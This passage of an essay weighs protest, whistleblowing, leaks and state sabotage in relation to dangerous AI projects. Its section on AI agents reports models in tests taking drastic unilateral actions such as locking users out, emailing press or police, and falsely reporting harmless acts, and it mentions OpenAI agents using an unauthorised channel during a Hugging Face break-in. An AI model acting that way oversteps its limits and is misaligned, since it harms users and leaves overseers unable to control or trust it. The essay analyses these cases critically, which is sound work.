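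These figures don't apply directly to AI, because opponents of AI in the United States want a new policy from an elected government, and a lone attacker isn't a campaign. Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation may apply better. AI companies depend on skilled staff, as governments depend on soldiers, and an engineer who might have joined a strike or signed a letter is unlikely to side with people who threaten engineers.

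Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters were violent, newspapers and politicians talked less about civil rights and more about crime. To test whether the violence changed votes, Wasow compared places that had more and less rain in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise affect an election seven months later. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

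The range is wide, and the method fails if rain is linked to voting in some other way, for instance because rainy regions were already changing politically. The 1992 Los Angeles riot seems to have had the opposite effect. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) compared votes on local measures before and after it, and found that support for spending on public schools rose.

The voters Wasow studied were reacting to unrest in over a hundred cities and to a long conflict over race, so one fire at a gate is unlikely to move an election. The change in news coverage is more relevant. Reporters covering the attack on Altman's home rightly wrote about the suspect, his state of mind and the charges against him. Readers would have learned little about whether the suspect's fears had any basis.

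Experiments can separate cause from effect more cleanly. Researchers show people accounts of a protest, varying only the tactics, and then ask how much they support the movement. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six such experiments, on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Harmful or highly disruptive tactics, such as vandalism and blocking roads, reduced support. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined many experiments and found that peaceful protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Violence lowered it by 0.04 of a standard deviation, but plausible values ranged from −0.19 to 0.12, so it may have had no effect.

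Some evidence also suggests that radicals can help moderates. In experiments on the animal-rights and climate movements, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one that used tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison. But this works only if the public can tell the two groups apart, and people who blamed everyone worried about extinction for the April attack did not make that distinction.

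The experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading a short text, so they can't show what legislators will do a year later. Journals may also be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. Still, the experiments are more relevant to AI than data on revolutions, because opponents of AI need the support of ordinary voters who know little about them. None of the studies tested an attack by one person on a company executive. The research gives opponents of AI a fairly good reason to protest peacefully and no good reason to expect violence to achieve anything, but it can't support precise predictions about a backlash.

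### An AI system that finds wrongdoing

An AI agent can also come across misconduct. Suppose the engineer's company has an agent assemble the safety assessment, and the agent finds the missing test runs before any employee does. Its manager tells it to leave them out. It could object, refuse to continue, or email the records to the attorney general without telling anyone.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often took drastic steps in tests where it had broad access to a computer, saw apparent serious wrongdoing, and had instructions to take initiative. These steps included actions such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police.

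In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once it has tried everything else. For now, though, Anthropic asks Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing". Claude may raise concerns, propose an alternative or decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would. It may also use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so. Anthropic admits that this policy can fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do.

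OpenAI reaches a similar position in a different way. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) bases the October 2026 revision on five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models work within boundaries that OpenAI sets and remain subject to human oversight. A 2025 version listed whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals a model must not adopt for itself. The October values don't settle every case, because minimising harm could be a reason to report. But an open refusal fits all five values, while an unauthorised email to the attorney general would be hard to reconcile with faithfulness and oversight.

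Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. An agent under this code could leave the assessment unfinished, but could not get around its access limits to send the records elsewhere. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

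All three companies have good reasons to prefer refusal, the first being that models still misjudge wrongdoing. When Anthropic released Petri, an automated tool for testing models, in October 2025, it said that some models had tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. The models seemed to be reacting to how closely the scenario resembled a story about wrongdoing. An agent may also see only a few of the relevant files, and it has no colleague to ask. A user could plant forged records to make it accuse a rival.

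These errors multiply when a model runs as many copies. If a model examined a million sets of company records a day and wrongly saw a serious crime in one of every 100,000, it would make ten false accusations daily. Asking other copies for a second opinion would not help much, because they share the same weights and are likely to make the same mistake. The usual remedy for the unilateralist's curse is a vote among parties with independent judgement, so the voters would have to be people or quite different models.

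Control is another reason for AI agents not to act alone. From outside, an agent that secretly sends files to an official for a good reason looks much like one that secretly sends them elsewhere for a bad reason. In July, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised channel on their way into Hugging Face. Companies can look for that kind of behaviour more easily if well-behaved models never have an excuse for it.

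This policy will leave some serious wrongs hidden. If agents take over employees' work, the only human who knows about the missing runs may be the manager who wants to hide them. The manager can replace an agent that refuses with a more obedient one within minutes, without telling anyone why. Developers could reduce this problem by giving agents an authorised way to alert someone outside the manager's control, such as a safety officer or a board committee. The recipient would check each alert, as an official checks a confidential report, so a mistaken alert would do little damage. If the company's leaders were the wrongdoers and controlled the channel, it would be useless, and an outside authority might have to receive the alerts instead.

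Even without such a channel, an open refusal can leave a record. The agent can tell the manager that the assessment would be false without the missing runs, decline to write it, and answer truthfully if an auditor later asks what happened. If the engineer finds the refusal in the project's records, they can take it to the attorney general.

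## When the wrongdoer is a state

In variant C, the engineer's company runs a classified project for a government, and the wrongdoers may be the officials supposed to supervise it. A government can therefore be harder to correct than a company, which might be a reason to permit more resistance. But governments, especially elected ones, claim a right to obedience that no company has, which might be a reason to permit less.

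### The moral parity thesis

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks people may do exactly as much to stop a government official's wrongdoing as to stop a civilian's. In *When May We Kill Government Agents?* (2016), he argues that if people may kill a civilian to stop an unjust act, they may also kill an official to stop the same act. His book *When All Else Fails* (2018) extends this "moral parity thesis" to lying, sabotage and publishing some state secrets. Under the opposing view, which he calls the special immunity thesis, resisting officials is subject to much stricter conditions than resisting private wrongdoers.

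Brennan's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, published in Reason, opens with a 2017 case from Euclid, Ohio. Police stopped a motorist for a minor traffic offence, threw him to the ground and kept beating him after he was helpless. If private thugs had done this, most people would accept a bystander using force to save him. Brennan asks why it should matter that the attackers were police, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does.

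Brennan's thesis in *When All Else Fails* concerns only force, deceit or sabotage that prevents a particular injustice, as The Philosophers' Magazine's review points out. Brennan does not defend using them to punish officials, change a policy or overthrow a government, and does not claim that resistance is often justified in practice.

The reviewer, an anarchist who agrees with Brennan, also noticed that the thesis is close to being true by definition. If somebody finds a feature that protects officials from resistance, Brennan can imagine a private person with the same feature. If it protects that person too, officials still have no *special* immunity. But officials may often have protective features that private people rarely have, and most of the real disagreement is about whether they do.

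### What might protect an official

The most obvious candidate is authority, the power to create a duty to obey just by issuing a command. Brennan doubts that any government has this power, because nobody signed a social contract or can easily opt out of one. Some philosophers, including Rawls, have argued that people who benefit from public goods owe the state obedience in return. Brennan answers that this might explain a duty to pay taxes or serve on a jury, but hardly a duty to let police return an escaped slave to a slaveholder.

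In a review of Brennan's *When All Else Fails*, Sepe objects that Brennan ignores better theories of legitimacy. On Thomas Christiano's theory, democratic decisions have authority because the process treats every citizen as an equal, so a citizen who forcibly stops what the majority chose gives their own opinion more weight than everyone else's. On Joseph Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate if people act better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

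Neither theory gives the officers in Euclid a right to beat anyone, but both have more force when reasonable people disagree, as they do about the danger of advanced AI. If a legislature debates and funds a national AI programme, Christiano's theory gives opponents a strong reason not to sabotage it. The reason is weaker for a classified programme, since voters can't approve a risk they don't know about. Raz's theory may apply differently to different people. A minister with secret intelligence probably understands a foreign threat better than the engineer does, but may understand the model less well.

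Officials may also act in good faith, because they have promised to follow orders or believe that their orders are lawful. Brennan replies that a promise to an employer can't cancel a third person's rights. If his co-author paid him to obey and then told him to hack the neighbours' email, his promise wouldn't excuse the hacking. Good faith can reduce an official's blame, but it can do the same for a company employee.

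A related argument is that officials usually know more than bystanders. A police officer holding someone down may have a good reason that passers-by can't see. Brennan accepts that this is a reason to be more cautious about resisting officials, and Sepe asks why that doesn't amount to special immunity. It comes close in practice, but a bystander who has watched the whole incident may know enough to intervene.

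Brennan's opponents also say that citizens should vote, protest or go to court instead. He agrees that violence is wrong if a peaceful method would work just as well, but points out that a letter to a newspaper won't save someone an officer is choking. This is convincing for an attack that will be over in minutes, but much less so for an AI programme that will run for years, because elections, hearings and lawsuits can take place while it continues.

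The most serious objection to moral parity is that people will misjudge when resistance is justified. Sepe describes an officer, A, using force on B. A bystander, C, thinks this is unjust and attacks A. Another bystander, D, thinks C is the wrongdoer and attacks C. Without a shared rule about whom to defer to, all four may end up fighting. People with bad motives could also pretend to be defending justice.

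Brennan answers that most people make the opposite mistake and obey officials they ought to resist. That is probably true, but the unilateralist's curse concerns the few who are most willing to act.

Finally, resistance might provoke the state to do something worse. In *Retaliation and Extortion*, Brennan notes that the mafia may retaliate too, and argues that if a threat of retaliation makes resistance wrong, it does so whoever makes the threat. He concedes that governments might be unusually able to retaliate. In that case people could seldom permissibly resist them, although the conditions for permissible resistance would be the same as against anyone else. He adds that democracies have not answered assassinations with mass killings. But a government can do harm without killing anyone, for instance by using an attack as a reason to make its AI programme more secret.

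### The same limits apply to states

If Brennan is right, defensive force against a government's AI project must meet the same conditions as defensive force against a company's. A forecast that AI may become uncontrollable in a few years meets those conditions no better when a state owns the laboratory than when a company does. Brennan also writes that violence is "rarely a good way to fix a systematic problem", and a national AI programme is a systematic problem.

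His theory fits emergencies better. One of his examples is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who threatened to fire on fellow soldiers in 1968 to stop them from massacring Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. By the same reasoning, if agents in a government laboratory's test were breaking into a hospital's systems, a technician who couldn't reach a superior could shut the test down. An OpenAI engineer could have done the same during the Hugging Face break-in.

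Under parity, officials have neither special protection nor special permission, so an intelligence officer who sabotages a foreign laboratory needs as good a moral justification as a private person would. A state may find it easier to show that it has good evidence and has tried negotiation, but it still has to show both.

### R v Jones and the missing superior

The law is harder to enforce against a national government than against a company. California can sue OpenAI, and a court can make the company obey. No higher authority can compel a national government in the same way, since the police, prosecutors and judges are part of it. Courts do rule against ministers and agencies, often on immigration or planning, but they are reluctant to judge decisions about war and defence.

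The leading British case is *R v Jones* (2006), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In February and March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, protesters entered two military sites in England. Margaret Jones and Paul Milling damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers at the Royal Air Force base at Fairford. Others chained themselves to tanks and other vehicles at Marchwood, a military port, and stopped loading there. Twenty people appealed to the Lords.

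They said they had been trying to prevent aggression, the crime of starting an unlawful war, for which the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders after the Second World War. An English statute of 1967 lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and the offence of aggravated trespass applies only to people who disrupt a *lawful* activity.

The Lords agreed that aggression is a crime in international law, but held unanimously that it is not one in English law, so the protesters could not rely on it. Lord Hoffmann gave two reasons. First, only Parliament may create new crimes, and it had not created this one. Second, the state itself commits aggression, so an English court would have to find that its own state had acted criminally, in a matter that the constitution leaves to the government's discretion. In a later case about the Iraq war, the High Court said that *Jones* still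 bound it (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2017).

Hoffmann added that the defence would have failed even if aggression had been an English crime. He said a court should not treat a protester as "the sheriff in a Western, the only law man in town". In his view, people in Britain who can't persuade the police, the courts or voters to act must go on campaigning. He allowed an exception for emergencies in which nobody has time to call for help. Three of the other four judges expressly agreed with him on this point.

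Hoffmann would judge a citizen's force against the state by asking what would happen if everybody claimed the same right, whereas Brennan, who defends moral parity, asks whether the particular act prevents an injustice. Hoffmann's answer is persuasive where courts and elections can deal with the complaint. It is weaker for the decision to go to war. The courts would not examine that decision and the bombing began on 20 March, long before any election, so the protesters could reply that neither could have helped them in time.

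The ruling still left the Fairford defendants a defence. Parliament had made war crimes part of English law in 2001, and prosecutors accepted that the defendants could argue they were preventing such crimes. In 2007 a jury acquitted two of them, Toby Olditch and Philip Pritchard, who had been on their way to disable American bombers.

Someone who damaged a military AI project in England would face most of the same obstacles. Parliament has passed no law against building a dangerous model for the armed forces, and a judge would probably treat the decision to build one as a matter of defence policy. Hoffmann still praised civil disobedience. He thought protesters should show restraint and accept their punishment, and that courts should consider their motives when sentencing.

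### Reporting a classified project

The engineer in variant C has a safer option than a protest, because American law provides ways to report secret wrongdoing. If the company works for the Pentagon, a federal statute protects its employees when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to a member of Congress, a responsible manager or an inspector general (a government department's internal watchdog). The protection applies even if no law has been broken, so the engineer may be better protected in variant C than in variant B, where a small private company has hidden the same results.

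That statute excludes work for intelligence agencies. Under a 1998 law, those agencies' employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Other rules forbid retaliation, but they rely mainly on the executive branch for enforcement, and the whistleblower can't simply sue.

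These channels depend on people whom a president can dismiss. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Congress received it within weeks, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. In January 2025 he dismissed about seventeen more inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

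If the engineer gives the records to a reporter instead, the Espionage Act of 1917 may apply. The Act prohibits passing national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it if the sender has reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The Act contains no public-interest defence, so a jury may never hear why the engineer did it. When Daniel Ellsberg's lawyer asked him at trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge would not let him answer.

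British law is similar. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers government contractors as well as officials, and in 2002 the House of Lords ruled in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, that the Act allows no public-interest defence. The judges said Shayler could have gone to authorised recipients, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence in 2020, but the National Security Act 2023 did not include one. Britain's whistleblowing law doesn't protect these disclosures either, because it excludes any disclosure that is itself a crime.

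Prosecutors sometimes drop cases against leakers, but nobody planning a leak could count on that. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in 2003 about an American plan to spy on United Nations delegates before the Iraq war. She intended to plead necessity, and her lawyers asked to see the government's legal advice on the war. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2004.

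### Sagar and Delmas on government leaks

A public-interest defence would need some test of which leaks are justified. Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, offers one in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He thinks states need secrets, but judges and legislators can't supervise that secrecy well because they depend on the executive for information. Leaks provide some of the missing oversight. But leakers act on their own authority, and the public often can't judge their decision without seeing everything they saw. Sagar therefore sets five conditions, which the table applies to Ellsberg and to Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed American surveillance programmes.

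| Sagar's condition | Ellsberg (1971) | Snowden (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| The leak exposes an abuse of power | Yes; governments had misled the public about Vietnam for years | Partly; an appeals court later found the mass collection of phone records unlawful, but other documents described ordinary foreign spying |
| The evidence is clear | Yes; it was the Pentagon's own history | Yes; the documents came from the agency |
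| The danger to the public is not disproportionate | Probably; the history was at least three years old | Disputed |
| The leaker discloses no more than necessary | Mostly; he held back the volumes on peace negotiations | Doubtful; he took a huge number of documents, though he asked reporters to select from them |
| The leaker gives their name | Yes; he surrendered and stood trial | Yes, but from abroad |

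Ellsberg had also tried to interest several senators before he went to the press. A judge dismissed the charges against him in 1973 because of government misconduct, which included a burglary at his psychiatrist's office. Snowden's case is harder. Judges had secretly approved the phone-records programme, so officials could say it was lawful when he exposed it. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

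Candice Delmas calls a government leak "political vigilantism" because the leaker takes over a decision about secrecy that the public has given to officials. She accepts more reasons than Sagar does for overriding the presumption against leaking. Exposing serious wrongdoing can outweigh it, but so can revealing a policy that citizens ought to know about and debate, even if the policy is legal. The phone-records programme that Snowden revealed is easily such a policy, regardless of the secret court's approval.

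In variant C, if officials ordered the company to hide the missing runs from the people deciding whether to use the model, that looks like an abuse of power, and both theories could support a leak once authorised channels had failed. If the officials knew about the runs and lawfully decided to accept the risk, Sagar's first condition may not hold. Delmas could still argue that the public should know its government is running a dangerous system.

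Neither theory would justify publishing hazardous technical details from the runs. Even saying only that the model had failed might reveal a secret programme, so a cleared legislator would be a much better recipient than a reporter. American legislators have immunity for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used it to put much of the Pentagon Papers on the public record.

### Contractors and companies with the state's approval

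Variant C leaves open whether the government is a wrongdoer or a victim. If the company hid the missing runs from the government, its client, the engineer could use the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf for lying to get paid. The complaint stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates, and the person who filed it can receive between 15% and 30% of any money recovered. A case about a secret programme may still fail if the government persuades a judge that disclosing the evidence would endanger national security.

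A contractor that follows orders can sometimes share the state's legal protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that people injured by faulty military equipment can't sue its maker under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that hid the runs from the Pentagon would lose this defence, but one that reported them and was ordered to continue might keep it.

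Morally, the danger still matters when the company is following an order. On Brennan's view, the contract doesn't shield the company's managers, just as a uniform doesn't shield a police officer. Responsibility may shift, however, if managers honestly report a fault to a competent client. They have then done more to protect the public than managers who conceal it, and officials who ignore the report deserve more of the blame.

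Many companies serve both the public and the armed forces. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon uses Google's general public cloud as well as separate secure networks, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular server holds military research or civilian data. The question became urgent in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates during a war with the United States and Israel.

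According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a military contract alone does not make a company's building a lawful target, even in wartime. The building itself must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt must generally presume that the building is civilian. Nobody has shown publicly that any army was using the two Amazon sites, and the strikes disrupted banking and food delivery across the Emirates. These rules govern armed conflict between states, so they give a private opponent of AI no right to attack anything. But if a state at war needs specific evidence about a building, someone who has only read about a contract lacks the evidence to claim that the people inside are part of a military threat.

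A state can also approve a private company's work without buying it. In *Monsanto v Tilly* (2000), which Hoffmann discussed in *Jones*, protesters had threatened to dig up genetically modified crops that the British government had licensed. The Court of Appeal held that they could not justify trespass by claiming to protect the public, because that was a government department's responsibility. The court held this even though the department would have refused to help. The protesters could have challenged the licence in court or campaigned for a new law.

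Official approval shows that someone with authority considered the question, so it deserves weight if the officials saw the relevant evidence. A licence that the company obtained with a false safety assessment deserves hardly any, but the sensible response is to show the licensing authority what it missed. If the officials already know and don't care, the complaint is about the government, and attacking the company would be an indirect way to pursue it.

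### When one state acts against another's AI project

A government that fears a foreign AI project has no court that can quickly order the project to stop. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter still forbids the government to threaten or use force against another state. The main exceptions are the other state's consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51.

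In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen apply these rules to sabotage of China's AI research. They conclude that developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not answer it with force in self-defence. In a precedent from a related field, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had called self-defence.

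Cyber operations are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) finds no internationally accepted test for when a cyberattack amounts to an armed attack. The National (2026) reports that UN negotiators considered a sentence that would have clarified when a cyberattack counts as force, but removed it after objections. The same article argues that most cyberattacks, including data theft, are illegal but don't amount to force, so they don't justify a military response.

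Corn and Jensen think some sabotage might break no international rule. They see no general ban on cyber sabotage, though it would be unlawful if it coerced another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Others would say that damaging computers on another state's territory violates its sovereignty. Governments disagree, and the United Kingdom has denied that sovereignty is a rule separate from the ban on coercion.

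A state can sometimes justify an otherwise illegal act as a countermeasure, meaning a response to another state's breach of international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, and must be proportionate to the injury. It can't involve force, and the state taking it should normally demand compliance first and choose measures it can reverse. Building a powerful model usually breaches no obligation, so it usually wouldn't justify a countermeasure. If two states had signed a treaty limiting training runs and one broke it, the other would have a much better case.

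International law also has a plea of necessity. A state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and if the breach doesn't seriously harm the essential interests of others. Like a protester in a California court, a government that fears superintelligence would have trouble proving that the peril is imminent and that it has no alternative. The plea can never excuse aggression.

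### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, and that governments should use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks is the safety adviser who objected when xAI dismissed Devin Kim, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

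The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. Its rivals can't trust it not to, and they can disable its project while it is still vulnerable. Knowing this, each state should hold back from seeking dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that states are therefore threatening preventive action rather than retaliation, unlike in nuclear deterrence. To make the threat less dangerous, states would discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, begin with mild measures, and let others verify what they were doing. The clearest limit would be on AI that designs its successors without human involvement.

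Several critics doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress. To illustrate, suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence, and that spies detect a real bid 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. Half of all alarms would then be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would be mistaken half the time.

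Self-improving AI could also advance so fast that rivals would have only days or weeks to respond, according to David Abecassis, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja summarise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that better inspection would let states set earlier limits.

It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals sabotage it, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state continues, because protecting the project would slow it down and choosing to protect it would reveal the state's intentions. But in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects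 became very hard to sabotage by means other than missile attack, deterrence would depend on threats of such attacks and become dangerously unstable.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk war if it saw clear signs that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The worst kind of deterrent would be one that nobody believes until the last moment, because leaders would have to decide in a panic.

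*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual threats of sabotage would probably be safer than an unrestrained arms race, but that states could still build AI that escapes their control. Deterrence is designed to stop a rival from winning, and it does less to stop a project that its own government wrongly believes is safe.

The proposal also has a legal and moral difficulty. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor, so its rivals are acting in self-defence. But on Corn and Jensen's reading of the Charter, sabotage that amounts to force cannot be justified as self-defence against research, because research is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but a state that acts before then will look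 like the aggressor to others.

If moral parity holds, the state must also meet the ordinary conditions for defensive force. Its case would be strongest if the project were plainly seeking domination, warnings and offers of inspection had come first, and the force used harmed no bystanders. A private person couldn't use this argument. MAIM depends on governments that can gather intelligence, announce limits, negotiate and call off a threat when the other side complies, and a lone saboteur can do none of these things.

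Other researchers would rather make states less afraid of coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, including that of the AI industry. Making the industry resilient is in tension with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to attack. But if it made its own laboratories very hard to attack, its rivals might conclude that it was preparing to dominate them.
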